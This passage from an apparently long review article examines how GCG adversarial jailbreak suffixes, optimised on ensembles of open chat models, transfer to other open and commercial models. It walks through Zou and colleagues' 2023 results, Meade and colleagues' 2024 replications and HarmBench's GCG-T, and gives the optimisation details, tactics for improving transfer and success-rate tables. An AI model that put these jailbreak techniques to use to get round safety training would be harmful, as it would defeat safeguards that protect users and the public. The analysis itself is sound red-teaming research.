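where m runs over the source models, j runs over the requests, and Lₘ is the loss from the first formula, computed on model m with the opening that belongs to request j. With 25 requests and two models the sum has 50 terms. GCG works as before, except that it builds the shortlists from the summed gradients and picks the swap with the lowest summed loss.

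Both sums have precedents in work on text. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019), Wallace, Feng and colleagues searched for short strings that would produce a chosen error when placed in front of any input, by minimizing the average loss over a set of inputs. They also tried using two source models in an attack on BiDAF, a model that answers a question by copying words from a paragraph. They put a string containing a false answer at the start of the paragraph and counted how often the model gave exactly that answer. They searched for the string first on one BiDAF model and then on two that differed only in their random starting weights, and tested the resulting strings on three other models.

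| Question type | Source models | First BiDAF model | QANet | BiDAF with ELMo | BiDAF with characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who | One | 48.3% | 21.9% | 4.2% | 15.4% |
| Who | Two | 34.4% | 28.9% | 7.3% | 33.5% |
| When | One | 44.0% | 20.8% | 31.4% | 18.0% |
| When | Two | 39.4% | 25.1% | 24.8% | 18.4% |
| Where | One | 46.7% | 9.4% | 5.9% | 9.4% |
| Where | Two | 42.9% | 14.4% | 30.7% | 8.4% |

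For "why" questions, both searches found the same string. Wallace and colleagues conclude that adding the second model improved transfer for the other question types. On average, it clearly did for "who" and "where", but for "when" the gains on two models did not make up for the loss on the third. Adding the second source model also made the string less effective on the first BiDAF model for all three types. This is expected, since a string that has to work on two models can't exploit the quirks of one as fully.

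When there are several requests, one may produce a much larger gradient than another. Zou and colleagues clip each gradient to a length of 1 before adding them up. They don't say why, but an example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose there are three possible replacement tokens and two requests, and a more negative gradient means a more promising token.

| | Token P | Token Q | Token R |
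|---|---|---|---|
| Request 1, original gradient | −8 | −6 | 0 |
| Request 2, original gradient | 0 | −0.6 | −0.8 |
| Sum of original gradients | −8 | −6.6 | −0.8 |
| Request 1, scaled to length 1 | −0.8 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Sum after scaling | −0.8 | −1.2 | −0.8 |

The original sum gives the tokens the same ranking as request 1 alone, so P comes first although it does nothing for request 2. After scaling, Q comes first because it helps both requests. However, the scaling affects only the shortlists. GCG adds the unscaled losses when it picks the winning swap, so a request or model with large differences in loss between the candidates can still decide the outcome.

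Zou and colleagues also add the requests one at a time, including the next one in the sum only when the suffix works on all those already there. They report that this gives better results than starting with all the requests, but give no figures or explanation. One likely reason is that the initial random string works on none of the requests, and a swap that helps one of 25 may be lost among the effects on the other 24. A suffix that already works on a few requests gives the search a better starting point.

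The order also saves computation. Measuring 512 candidate swaps on one request takes 512 runs of each source model, while measuring them on 25 requests takes 12,800 runs of each, or 25,600 in total with two models. But a search that gets stuck on an early request never reaches the later ones, so a paper may describe a suffix as optimized on 25 requests when some of them had no influence on it.

### Why the first source models were so alike

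Zou and colleagues could combine only models that shared a tokenizer, but the models could differ in size. Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B have embeddings of different lengths, so an attack on the embeddings could not simply add their gradients, but each entry in their gradients over the vocabulary corresponds to the same token in both models. Zou and colleagues could therefore optimize on both without changing the algorithm.

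They made three suffixes for their transfer tests. Two came from searches on Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B with different random seeds. For the third, they kept the same 25 requests and added Guanaco-7B and Guanaco-13B, chat models that another group had trained. All four models share a tokenizer because they are fine-tuned versions of Meta's LLaMA models. Vicuna-7B and Guanaco-7B began with the same weights, as did the two 13B models, so the four-model ensemble contained only two separately trained base models, both from the same Meta release.

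Two chat models built on the same base probably have many quirks in common, and a suffix can exploit a shared quirk without becoming any more general. Suffixes optimized on these ensembles worked on some commercial models, with success rates from about 2% on Claude 2 to almost 88% on GPT-3.5. But the design can't show how well a more varied ensemble would have worked.

Later work kept the shared-tokenizer restriction for some time. Li and colleagues call a shared tokenizer a prerequisite for attacking several models together, and they used Vicuna and its variants. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) still describes the multi-model version of GCG as an option for models with a shared tokenizer.

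Only building the shortlists requires a shared tokenizer, because any model can compute its loss on a candidate given as plain text. An attacker could therefore build the shortlist with one family of models and choose among the candidates by their loss on models from other families, or use no gradients at all, as Nurlanov and colleagues did in 2026.

### Choosing one swap for two models

The optimizer uses the sum of the losses to trade off one source model against another. In the invented example below, a suffix has a loss of 2.3 on source model A and 1.9 on source model B for a single request, and the optimizer compares three swaps.

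| | Loss on A | Loss on B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current suffix | 2.3 | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| Swap 1 | 0.3 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| Swap 2 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Swap 3 | 2.2 | 0.2 | 2.4 |

Optimizing on A alone would select swap 1, which makes the suffix worse on B, and optimizing on B alone would select swap 3, which barely changes the loss on A. The summed loss is lowest for swap 2, the only one that helps substantially on both models. An ensemble is meant to favor changes that work reasonably well on both models over changes that exploit a quirk of one.

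Suppose the batch also contains swap 4, with a loss of 0.1 on A and 1.8 on B. Its sum is 1.9, so the optimizer chooses it over swap 2, even though it lowers the loss on B only from 1.9 to 1.8. The large gain on A makes up for the lack of progress on B. With swap 4, A gives the affirmative opening about 90% of the time and B about 17% of the time, whereas swap 2 would have brought them to 37% and 33%. Averaging the two probabilities, as in one of the image methods, would also select swap 4 and would rank swap 2 last.

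Giving B more weight could fix this, but the right weight is hard to find. If the loss on B counts double, swap 3 wins with a total of 2.6, which leaves A with the high loss instead. Swap 2 wins only if the weight on B is between about 1.29 and 1.33 times the weight on A, a range the attacker can't know in advance. Choosing the swap whose larger loss is smallest would pick swap 2 without any weights, because its larger loss is 1.1 and those of the others are 1.8 or more. But under that rule, one very resistant source model would control every choice.

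The imbalance may correct itself over many steps. After swap 4, the loss on A can fall by at most another 0.1, so most further progress has to come from B. But a swap that lowers the loss on B by 0.5 and raises the loss on A by 0.6 increases the total, so the search will prefer a swap that changes nothing, and it may get stuck with a suffix that works on A and not on B. A suffix can therefore have a low total loss but in effect only one source model, so the loss and success rate on each source model are worth checking separately.

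Nurlanov and colleagues later adjusted how much each source model counted during the search, giving more weight to those on which the suffix did not yet work. Their ablation experiments, which remove one component at a time, test other parts of the method, so it is unclear how much this adjustment contributes to transfer.

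## 2023: What the added source models changed

Zou and colleagues compared suffixes optimized on two source models with a suffix optimized on four. They appended each suffix to 388 harmful requests that they had not used in the search and sent the prompts to five commercial models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 1 and Claude 2, and Google's PaLM-2. The model they call Claude 1 was Claude Instant, a lighter model than Claude 2. They also sent the requests alone, and with a plain-English instruction to begin the answer with "Sure, here's".

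### Two source models against four

The two-source column gives the better of the two Vicuna suffixes, and the four-source column the one suffix optimized on the Vicuna and Guanaco models together.

| Target | Request alone | "Sure, here's" | Two sources | Four sources | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 5.7% | 34.3% | 47.4% | +13.1 |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 13.1% | 34.5% | 29.1% | −5.4 |
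| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.6% | 37.6% | +35.0 |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% | +1.8 |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 31.7% | 36.1% | +4.4 |
| Mean | 2.0% | 3.8% | 20.6% | 30.4% | +9.8 |

The five changes add up to 48.9 points, and Claude 1 accounts for 35.0 of them, about 72%. The mean over the other four targets rises only from 25.1% to 28.6%.

Of the 388 requests, the number that succeeded rose from 10 to 146 on Claude 1 and fell from 134 to 113 on GPT-4. If one treats the requests as a random sample and the two columns as independent, the difference between two rates of about a third has a standard error of roughly 3.4 percentage points. The changes on GPT-4 and PaLM-2 are less than two standard errors, so they could easily come from the choice of requests. The changes on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1 are too large to explain this way. This calculation leaves out chance variation in the suffix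 search, which is probably the larger source of error.

The PaLM-2 figures also measure something different from the others. Zou and colleagues turned off randomness in the OpenAI and Anthropic models and took one answer per request. They kept PaLM-2's default randomness because it produced more harmful answers, sampled eight answers per request, and counted a success if any of the eight was harmful. If the samples are independent, an "any of eight" rate of 31.7% means that a single answer would have been harmful between 4.7% and 31.7% of the time on average. The rate would be 4.7% if all requests were equally hard, and 31.7% if each request either always or never worked. The five-target mean therefore averages two different measures.

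The way success was judged adds some uncertainty too. Zou and colleagues counted an answer as a success if the model made a reasonable attempt to carry out the request, and wrote that this might require human judgment. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) report in *SmoothLLM* that the published code relies on a list of refusal phrases. The list for commercial models is much longer than the one for open models and includes "illegal", "legally" and "creativity", so a harmful answer containing one of these words would count as a refusal. Applying the same rule to both columns removes only some of the error from the comparison, because different suffixes can provoke different kinds of bad answer.

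### One search on four models

Zou and colleagues ran the four-model search once. Meade and colleagues ran repeat searches on Llama-2-7B-Chat and found that changing only the random seed can produce suffixes of very different quality. One suffix that happens to work on Claude 1 would be enough to produce most of the gain in the table.

The comparison also favors the two-source column, which reports the better of two attempts. As a hypothetical example, if a search were equally likely to produce a suffix with any success rate from 0% to 40%, one search would average 20% and the better of two would average 26.7%. A four-source suffix with the same expected quality would then look almost 7 points worse. The true benefit of the larger ensemble may therefore be greater than the table shows, but a single search is not enough to estimate it.

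A bigger problem is that adding the two Guanaco models changed both the number and the kind of source models. Like source B in the linear example, Guanaco may just be a better source than Vicuna for transfer to Claude 1. Zou and colleagues did not test this by searching on the two Guanaco models alone. If a suffix from that search had also worked on about 38% of requests to Claude 1, the number of models would have had little to do with the result. They also did not add two more versions of Vicuna in place of the Guanaco models, which would have tested whether a larger ensemble of very similar models transfers better.

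The four-model search also used about twice as much computation, because it ran every candidate suffix on four models instead of two for the same 500 steps. All four source models still descended from LLaMA.

Transfer may not need an ensemble. According to *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, part of the later work on choosing source models, GCG suffixes transfer even when the search uses one model and one request.

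Robey and colleagues provide a rough comparison with single sources. They tried to reproduce the two-source column using Vicuna-13B alone, then Llama-2-7B-Chat alone.

| Target | Vicuna-13B alone | Llama-2-7B-Chat alone | Both Vicunas (Zou and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 28.7% | 16.6% | 34.3% |
| GPT-4 | 5.6% | 2.7% | 34.5% |
| Claude 1 | 1.3% | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| Claude 2 | 1.6% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
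| PaLM-2 | 24.9% | 27.9% | 31.7% |

Apart from GPT-4, optimizing on the single Vicuna model did nearly as well as optimizing on the pair, with a mean of 14.1% against 17.2%. Reporting the better of two suffixes could explain the whole gap. The comparison is loose because Robey and colleagues ran one trial at a later date and may have used a different version of Vicuna. They attribute the collapse on GPT-4 to changes that OpenAI made after Zou and colleagues published, about two months earlier. If they are right, the GPT-4 row shows how quickly a hosted model can change, not the effect of the added source models.

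### Conflicting descriptions of the source set

Zou and colleagues describe the source models in three ways, so readers who cite the paper need to check which description they are using. The abstract lists Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B, and the introduction adds Guanaco-7B. The section on the transfer experiment describes the two searches on the Vicuna pair and the one search on four models, which matches the labels in the results table.

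The paper's headline numbers also vary. One overview gives 87.9% on GPT-3.5 and 53.6% on GPT-4 and attributes both to suffixes optimized on the two Vicunas. The table gives 86.6% and 46.9% and attributes them to Vicuna and Guanaco together. The introduction gives "up to 84%" for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The numerical differences are small, but a reader who relied on the overview would conclude that two source models were enough to reach 87.9% on GPT-3.5, while the table gives 34.3% for the better two-source suffix.

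The results on open models have a similar problem. Zou and colleagues also tested the suffixes on models such as Pythia-12B, Falcon-7B and ChatGLM-6B, and plotted the results in a bar chart. According to the text, each bar shows the best of the three suffixes, but according to the caption it shows their average. The success rate was close to 100% on several of these models, but on Pythia-12B the plain "Sure, here's" instruction did equally well, so a high rate there doesn't show that a suffix is strong.

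### Where the 86.6% comes from

The 86.6% on GPT-3.5 comes from the attempt ensemble, which tries the three short suffixes and the long one that joins them. The table below shows how the success rate changed when Zou and colleagues joined the suffixes and when they tried all four.

| Target | Best short suffix | Three suffixes joined | Any of the four works |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 47.4% | 79.6% | 86.6% |
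| GPT-4 | 34.5% | 24.2% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 37.6% | 38.4% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 1.8% | 1.3% | 2.1% |
| PaLM-2 | 36.1% | 14.4% | 66.0% |

On GPT-3.5, the success rate rose by 52.3 points from the better Vicuna suffix to the attempt ensemble. The four-model search added 13.1 of those points, joining the suffixes added 32.2, and making all four attempts added 7.0. About three-quarters of the rise came from what Zou and colleagues did with the finished suffixes.

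Joining the short suffixes into one long suffix didn't help on every model. The long suffix did worse than the best short one on GPT-4, because GPT-4 more often failed to parse the input and replied with a request for clarification. On PaLM-2, the long suffix worked less than half as often as the best short one.

The attempt ensemble on GPT-4 beat its best member by 12.4 points, so the suffixes worked on partly different requests. The gain on PaLM-2 was larger, but each suffix got eight answers there, so every request had up to 32 chances to succeed. If the successes of the better Vicuna suffix, the four-source suffix and the joined suffix were independent, at least one of the three would work on 1 − 0.683 × 0.639 × 0.856, or about 63%, of requests. The reported 66.0%, which includes the remaining Vicuna suffix, is close to that. A single suffix with more attempts might have produced much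 of the same gain.

Zou and colleagues don't report an attempt ensemble made only of the two-source suffixes, so we can't tell how much the four-source suffix contributed to the combined rates. On GPT-3.5, one of them also reworded the requests that still failed with the fixed suffixes, spending at most 30 seconds on each, and raised the success rate to nearly 100%. That figure depends on a person reacting to the target's refusals, so it is not a transfer result.

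### More steps and less transfer

Zou and colleagues tracked the success rate on the commercial models during the four-model search. In the first half, the loss on the source models fell steeply and transfer improved, but in the second half the loss flattened and transfer got worse. They took this as a possible sign of overfitting to the source models. Dong and colleagues had seen a similar pattern on images.

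The curve comes from the larger of the two ensembles, so using four related models did not prevent the decline. The suffix may have overfit to those models, or it may have become too specialized to the wording of the 25 requests used in the search. Alternatively, the search may have kept raising the probability of the affirmative opening without making the rest of the answer more harmful. Testing the suffix on new requests to the source models at each step would have helped to separate these explanations. If the suffix kept improving on those requests while it got worse on the commercial models, overfitting to the source models would be the likelier cause.

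This affects the main comparison because Zou and colleagues took the lowest-loss suffix from each run, which will often be a late one. An earlier suffix from the four-model search might have transferred better. But an attacker who uses the success rate on GPT-4 to decide when to stop is getting feedback from the target, so the result no longer measures transfer in the strict sense. The attacker could avoid this by holding out an open model and stopping when the suffix stops improving on it.

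The loss can be a poor guide even on the model under attack. *AmpleGCG* (2024) plotted the loss of the candidate suffixes that GCG sampled for one request to Llama-2-7B-Chat, marked which ones worked, and concluded that a suffix's loss did not reliably indicate whether it would succeed. It therefore kept and tried all the sampled suffixes, which is again an attempt ensemble.

Zou and colleagues also noticed, anecdotally, that suffixes optimized on several models and requests were more likely to have some readable structure. Parts of one read like an instruction to restate the request and begin with "Sure". This could help explain transfer, since any model that understands English could follow a readable instruction, while a meaningless string would have to work by exploiting something particular to a model. But the plain-English version of that instruction worked on 5.7% of requests to GPT-3.5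 and none to Claude 1, so the readable meaning can't be the main reason the suffixes worked.

### Vicuna, ChatGPT and Claude

Zou and colleagues attributed the strong results on OpenAI's models to distillation, since a suffix that exploits Vicuna may exploit habits Vicuna copied from ChatGPT. The two-source results fit this explanation at first sight, with success rates of about 34% on both GPT models but only 2.6% and 0.0% on the Claude models.

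It is unclear whether the PaLM-2 result fits the conjecture. Google built PaLM-2 separately, yet the two-source suffix still reached 31.7% on it. With eight answers per request, the rate for a single answer could be as low as 4.7%, which would fit the conjecture, or as high as 31.7%, which would count against it. The conjecture doesn't explain why adding Guanaco raised the rate on Claude 1 by 35 points, the biggest change in the table. Zou and colleagues name no link between Guanaco and Claude.

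Robey and colleagues' two single-source suffix sets offer a slightly better test, though they did not run them for this purpose. The suffixes optimized on Vicuna did better than those optimized on Llama 2 against GPT-3.5 (28.7% to 16.6%) but worse against PaLM-2 (24.9% to 27.9%). If Vicuna were simply the better source, its suffixes should have done better on both. An advantage only on OpenAI's model is what we would expect if it came from distillation. But the evidence is limited to two sources and two usable targets, and Vicuna and Llama 2 also differ in their safety training.

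Zou and colleagues tested suffixes optimized on LLaMA models that had been fine-tuned on Claude's outputs. These had a higher average success rate on a set of commercial models than suffixes from the other sources. Under the conjecture, they should work better on Claude in particular, and an average over all the targets can't show whether they did. The invented figures below illustrate this.

| Source model | On GPT | On Claude | Average |
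|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned on ChatGPT | 40% | 4% | 22% |
| Tuned on Claude, if distillation matters | 20% | 34% | 27% |
| Tuned on Claude, if it is just a better source | 48% | 6% | 27% |

The last two rows have the same average, but only the middle row supports the conjecture. Zou and colleagues seem to have considered the question open, because in their discussion they still call building distilled versions of Claude and GPT-4 the "ultimate test" of the idea.

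Suffixes also worked to some degree on Bard, Google's chatbot, and on Claude, although the developers probably built and trained these models quite differently. They therefore suggest that some transfer may be normal between any language models trained on similar text, which is close to Ilyas and colleagues' account of fragile features in images. This explanation and distillation can both be true, with shared text producing a little transfer everywhere and distillation adding more between particular pairs. Later studies measured the similarity between source and target directly.

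Zou and colleagues believed that Anthropic's chat interface had a filter that blocked some requests before they reached Claude, while the programming interface (API) did not. They set Claude's randomness to zero for the table, which suggests that they used the API. If so, the filter can't explain Claude's low rates there.

### Targets that no longer exist

Nobody can now repeat the experiment exactly, because OpenAI has retired the models. Its *Deprecations* page lists shutdown dates of 13 September 2024 for the GPT-3.5 version in the table and 26 March 2026 for the GPT-4 version. Zou and colleagues had warned OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing, and expected their examples to stop working. The table is best read as a record of how a few commercial models behaved in mid-2023.

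Success rates on newer models are much lower in the closest recent test. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) studies prompt injection, a different attack in which the attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. The researchers optimized GCG strings on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and tried them on seven others. Strings optimized to work across many tasks succeeded 36.0% of the time on the larger Qwen3-32B, 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and less than 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Because the experiment used only one source model, it can't show whether a source ensemble would have raised the rates on the newer models.

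## 2024: Independent tests on models outside the source family

The 2023 transfer rates were based on a few searches and measured on hosted models that their owners could change at any time. Meade and colleagues ran every search three times and tested the suffixes on open models.

### The 2023 source sets on thirteen open models

Meade and colleagues rebuilt three sets of source models: Vicuna-7B alone, the two Vicunas, and the two Vicunas with the two Guanacos. They credit all three sets to Zou and colleagues, but the 2023 transfer experiment did not include a suffix optimized on Vicuna-7B alone. Meade and colleagues ran GCG three times on each set and kept the lowest-loss suffix from each run, nine in total.

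Mazeika and colleagues used a newer Vicuna, version 1.5, which they say was built on Llama 2 instead of the first LLaMA. The four models in the rebuilt set therefore derive from two Meta releases instead of one. Vicuna-7B also has the same base model as Llama-2-7B-Chat, one of the targets.

The 2023 requests came from AdvBench, a list of 520 that Zou and colleagues compiled. Many are near-repeats: the word "bomb" appears in 25, and Mazeika and colleagues count only 58 distinct behaviors. Meade and colleagues therefore used a more varied subset of 50 compiled by another group. They drew 25 of these at random for the search and measured transfer on the same 25. This should favor the suffix, which has to work on a new model but not on new requests. Each request counts for 4 points of attack success rate (ASR), so a mean over three suffixes moves in steps of 1.3 points. Llama-Guard, a classifier,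 read each request and answer and labeled the answer harmful or harmless.

The 13 models were the four source models, Koala-7B, MPT-7B-Chat, OpenChat-3.5-7B, two sizes each of Llama 2 Chat and Gemma, and two versions of Starling-7B, α and β. Suffixes optimized on the Vicunas transferred to Guanaco-7B, and suffixes from two of the three source sets showed some transfer to MPT-7B-Chat. OpenChat-3.5-7B was resistant, although it had been aligned only by fine-tuning. Transfer was weakest on Llama 2, Gemma and Starling, and the mean ΔASR was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Starling-7B-β.

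These three models gave no harmful answers to the plain AdvBench requests, so there was no baseline to subtract, and a mean of zero implies that none of the nine suffixes got a harmful answer from them. This is strong evidence about those nine suffixes but weaker evidence about the method, because even if 28% of searches produced a suffix that worked on Gemma-7B, all nine searches would still fail about 5% of the time.

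### Searching on the resistant models themselves

A suffix optimized on Vicuna might fail on Llama 2 because Vicuna is too easy to attack. Meade and colleagues therefore also ran GCG on the six preference-optimized models, again three times per source set. The nine source sets were the six models individually and three pairs (the two Llama 2 Chat models, the two Gemmas and the two Starlings). The researchers could not mix families because the tokenizers differ, so they did not test whether a varied ensemble of resistant models would do better.

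None of the nine sets produced suffixes that transferred consistently to other models, and suffixes optimized on pairs of models did no better than those optimized on single models when tested on targets outside the pair. No suffix worked on either Llama 2 Chat model unless the search had included that model.

Many of these suffixes also failed on their own source models. The three suffixes optimized on Llama-2-13B-Chat had a mean ΔASR of 4.0 points on that model. Two of them produced no harmful answers, so the third must have worked on 3 of the 25 requests. Adding Llama-2-7B-Chat as a second source didn't solve the problem, since two of the three suffixes from that pair drew no harmful answers from either model.

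A suffix that doesn't work on its own source model provides little evidence about transfer. For Llama-2-13B-Chat, the experiment mostly shows that it is hard to find a working suffix with GCG. Llama-2-7B-Chat is a fairer test because GCG sometimes succeeds on it. When Meade and colleagues repeated the original single-model experiment with a refusal-phrase judge, their three suffixes had an average success rate of 50% on the requests used in the search, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. If the suffixes in the transfer test were about as good, their failure on the 13B model was a real failure to transfer.

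### Fine-tuned targets

To test whether safety training explains the difference, Meade and colleagues fine-tuned their own models from the Llama-2-7B base. They trained DistilLlama2-7B partly on Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers, Saferpaca-7B on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus 2,000 safety examples, and SelfAlign-7B on examples that a base model had written by following a short list of human-written guidelines.

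Without a suffix, all three models looked fairly safe. Even the worst, SelfAlign-7B, gave harmful answers to only 4.8% of requests on average. But GCG reached a high ΔASR on each of them within the first few steps, while on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Starling-7B-β it was much slower and reached a lower ΔASR.

Suffixes optimized on other models showed a similar pattern. Meade and colleagues produced 63 suffixes in total from 21 source sets. For each target, they reported the source set that transferred best, excluding searches on the target itself. Picking the best of about 20 sets makes the attack look stronger, yet they still saw almost no transfer to Llama-2-7B-Chat and Starling-7B-β, while Koala-7B and Saferpaca-7B were easy targets. If none of about 60 searches gives a suffix that works on a target, the true share of successful searches is probably below 5%, a much tighter limit than nine searches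 allow.

DistilLlama2-7B makes the cleanest comparison because it has the same base model as Llama-2-7B-Chat. A suffix breaks it far more easily. Llama-2-7B-Chat's resistance may not come from preference optimization itself, because Meta also had people attack the model by hand over several rounds and trained it on the results. Comparing the finished models can't separate the effects of these steps.

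Suffixes optimized directly on four of the fine-tuned models also worked on requests that the search had not used. Their ΔASR was higher on 25 new AdvBench requests than on the original 25, and they worked almost equally well on three sets from other sources. They did worse on a fourth set, Q-Harm, though some of its entries are harmless, such as a question about which country the Dutch live in. All the requests were short, so Meade and colleagues could not say whether the suffixes would work on longer ones.

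### How both papers can be right

Meade and colleagues write that their results do not contradict those of Zou and colleagues, which they checked under the original conditions. They optimized three suffixes on the four-model set, using 25 random AdvBench requests instead of the varied ones, and tested them on the 388 held-out requests with the refusal-phrase judge. On the four open models they tried, success rates were similar to those of 2023, and sometimes higher on Guanaco-7B and MPT-7B-Chat. They also reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5, again with the refusal-phrase judge, but saw little transfer to GPT-4.

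The 2024 results differed from those of 2023 mainly because of the choice of targets. The open targets in 2023 did not include models with RLHF or DPO safety training, and the models with that training resisted the suffixes in 2024. The commercial targets in 2023 had such training, but Zou and colleagues could point to distillation from ChatGPT as a reason GPT-3.5 might be an exception.

The judge also changed, which could make transfer look weaker or stronger. When Mazeika and colleagues tested Llama-Guard on difficult cases, it correctly judged only 50.8% of answers that begin with a refusal and then comply. Missing such answers would make transfer look weaker, although Meade and colleagues cut answers off at 64 tokens, which leaves little room for a model to refuse and then comply. Llama-Guard correctly judged 72.8% of harmful answers to some other request, which should count as failed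 attacks. Counting them as successes would make transfer look stronger. Meade and colleagues list as a limitation that they checked whether answers were harmful but not whether they were relevant or useful.

Much of the disagreement arises because the two papers tested different claims. Zou and colleagues showed that some suffixes work on some models that were not used in the search. Meade and colleagues asked whether GCG produces such suffixes reliably (in most runs) and whether they transfer consistently (to most other models). A suffix that breaks only GPT-3.5, Guanaco-7B and MPT-7B-Chat meets the 2023 standard but not the 2024 one. Meade and colleagues say that suffixes that transfer to preference-optimized models may exist, and that they have shown only how hard it is to find them with GCG.

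The later title is also more cautious. In *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025) describe a belief that suffixes are "highly transferable", while the 2024 version's abstract said "universally transferable". Ball and colleagues, however, still call the transferability of suffixes "empirically well-established".

The negative result has two further limits. GCG was the only optimizer, so a better one might find transferable suffixes where GCG doesn't. Each run also had at most 24 hours, and many runs on preference-optimized models ended without a working suffix. Meade and colleagues reply that this is already more computation than an average attacker can afford. That is a fair answer about practical risk, but a well-funded attacker could run longer searches.

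### GCG-T in HarmBench

Mazeika and colleagues compared three forms of GCG. Plain *GCG* searches for a new suffix for each request, while *GCG-M* searches for one universal suffix, and both run on the model under attack. *GCG-T* searches for a universal suffix on four source models: Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-2-13B-Chat, Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B. Half of this ensemble, the two Llama-2-Chat models, is resistant, unlike the 2023 ensembles. The ensemble still contains only two separately trained base models, because the Vicunas are version 1.5, which is fine-tuned from Llama 2.

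The table gives the success rates on HarmBench's 200 standard requests, which come without accompanying text. Each rate is an average over all attempts, not the share of requests for which at least one attempt succeeded. The judge, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2 that reads up to 512 tokens of each answer, agreed with human labels 93.2% of the time.

| Model | Relation to the sources | Request alone | GCG | GCG-M | GCG-T |
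|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Source | 0.0% | 34.5% | 20.0% | 16.8% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | Source | 0.5% | 28.0% | 8.7% | 13.0% |
| Vicuna-7B | Source | 21.5% | 90.0% | 85.2% | 83.7% |
| Vicuna-13B | Source | 13.5% | 87.0% | 80.2% | 71.8% |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | Same release | 0.0% | 36.0% | 5.5% | 15.2% |
| Orca 2 7B | Built on Llama 2 | 41.0% | 56.0% | 46.3% | 82.4% |
| Baichuan 2 7B | Unrelated | 14.0% | 80.5% | 62.8% | 64.0% |
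| Qwen 7B | Unrelated | 7.0% | 79.5% | 73.3% | 48.4% |
| Mistral 7B | Unrelated | 46.0% | 88.0% | 83.9% | 84.3% |
| Zephyr 7B | Unrelated | 83.0% | 90.5% | 82.7% | 78.6% |

GCG-T worked on most requests to the Vicuna models but on fewer than one in five requests to the Llama 2 models, although all four were source models in the search. A summed loss allows this imbalance because low loss on some models can offset high loss on others.

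GCG-T did about as well on Llama-2-70B-Chat, which was not a source model, as on the two smaller Llama 2 models, and nearly three times as well as a GCG-M search run directly on the 70B model. Meade and colleagues, by contrast, found that suffixes didn't transfer between sizes of Llama 2. The two Vicunas may have helped the GCG-T search, since a suffix that already works on an easy model could be a better starting point than a random one. But GCG-T did slightly worse than GCG-M on the 7B model, so luck in the searches is an equally good explanation.

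GCG-T transferred well to unrelated open models. Compared with the plain request, it raised the success rate by an average of 37.5 percentage points on its four source models and 40.0 points on seven unrelated ones (two sizes of Baichuan 2, three of Qwen, Mistral 7B and its larger relative Mixtral). The averages were this close partly because two of the four source models were very resistant.

Zephyr 7B complied 78.6% of the time with the suffix, slightly less often than with the plain request. SOLAR 10.7B, another open model, went from 74.0% without the suffix to 74.9% with it. The suffix added little or nothing on either model, so their high GCG-T rates don't show that they are easy targets for transfer.

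On Orca 2 7B, a suffix optimized on other models beat a direct search by 26 points. On the 13B version, the GCG-M suffix succeeded on 28.8% of requests, compared with 44.0% for the request alone. In these cases GCG lowered its loss without making the model more harmful, and may have confused it. A direct search is usually the upper limit for a transferred suffix, but it may not be when the optimizer is this unreliable.

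These results also make the distinction between preference-optimized and fine-tuned models less clear. Zephyr's developers used DPO to make the model more helpful but did not train it to avoid harm, so DPO alone evidently gives no protection. Baichuan 2's developers did aim for safety, using reinforcement learning with a reward for harmlessness and testing by people who tried to break the model. GCG-T still succeeded on 64.0% of requests to the 7B version and 58.6% to the 13B version. If Meade and colleagues had included Baichuan 2, their division would probably have looked less clean.

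Starling and OpenChat also behave differently in the two studies. They gave harmful answers to 65.0% and 50.5% of the plain HarmBench requests, but to none of the AdvBench requests that Meade and colleagues sent. GCG-T raised the HarmBench rates to 75.0% and 79.1%. The studies used different requests and judges, but another likely cause is that Meade and colleagues ran both models with Llama 2's system message, which tells the model to be safe and to avoid harmful content. The message can't explain all of the resistance, because GCG quickly broke DistilLlama2-7B, Saferpaca-7B and SelfAlign-7B, which they had trained with the same message. Transfer to Gemma 7B was also zero, and Gemma had no system message.

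On closed models the gains were smaller and less even:

| Target | Request alone | GCG-T | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, June 2023 | 16.5% | 45.6% | +29.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, November 2023 | 35.0% | 55.8% | +20.8 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 10.0% | 14.0% | +4.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | 7.0% | 21.0% | +14.0 |
| Claude 1 | 1.5% | 11.0% | +9.5 |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.2% | +1.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0.0% | 1.1% | +1.1 |
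| Gemini Pro | 11.5% | 15.6% | +4.1 |

The mean gain is 10.5 points, about a quarter of the gain on the seven unrelated open models. With 200 requests, a difference of 4 points is little more than one standard error, so there is no clear effect on the June GPT-4 or Gemini Pro. The results on OpenAI's models agree with the replication by Meade and colleagues, with real transfer to GPT-3.5 and little to GPT-4, except that GPT-4 Turbo was somewhat more vulnerable.

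Mazeika and colleagues report that the APIs for Claude and Gemini include filters that users can't switch off, so the figures for both measure the filters as well as the models. Zou and colleagues believed in 2023 that Anthropic's API had no such filters, so either the service changed or one of the two groups was wrong.

Results on the closed models depended on the kind of request too. HarmBench has 100 *contextual* requests, each of which refers to an accompanying passage of text. The June version of GPT-4 complied with 52.0% of these without a suffix and 47.5% with the GCG-T suffix. A suffix has less room to raise compliance when a model already answers half the requests, and here it may have lowered it.

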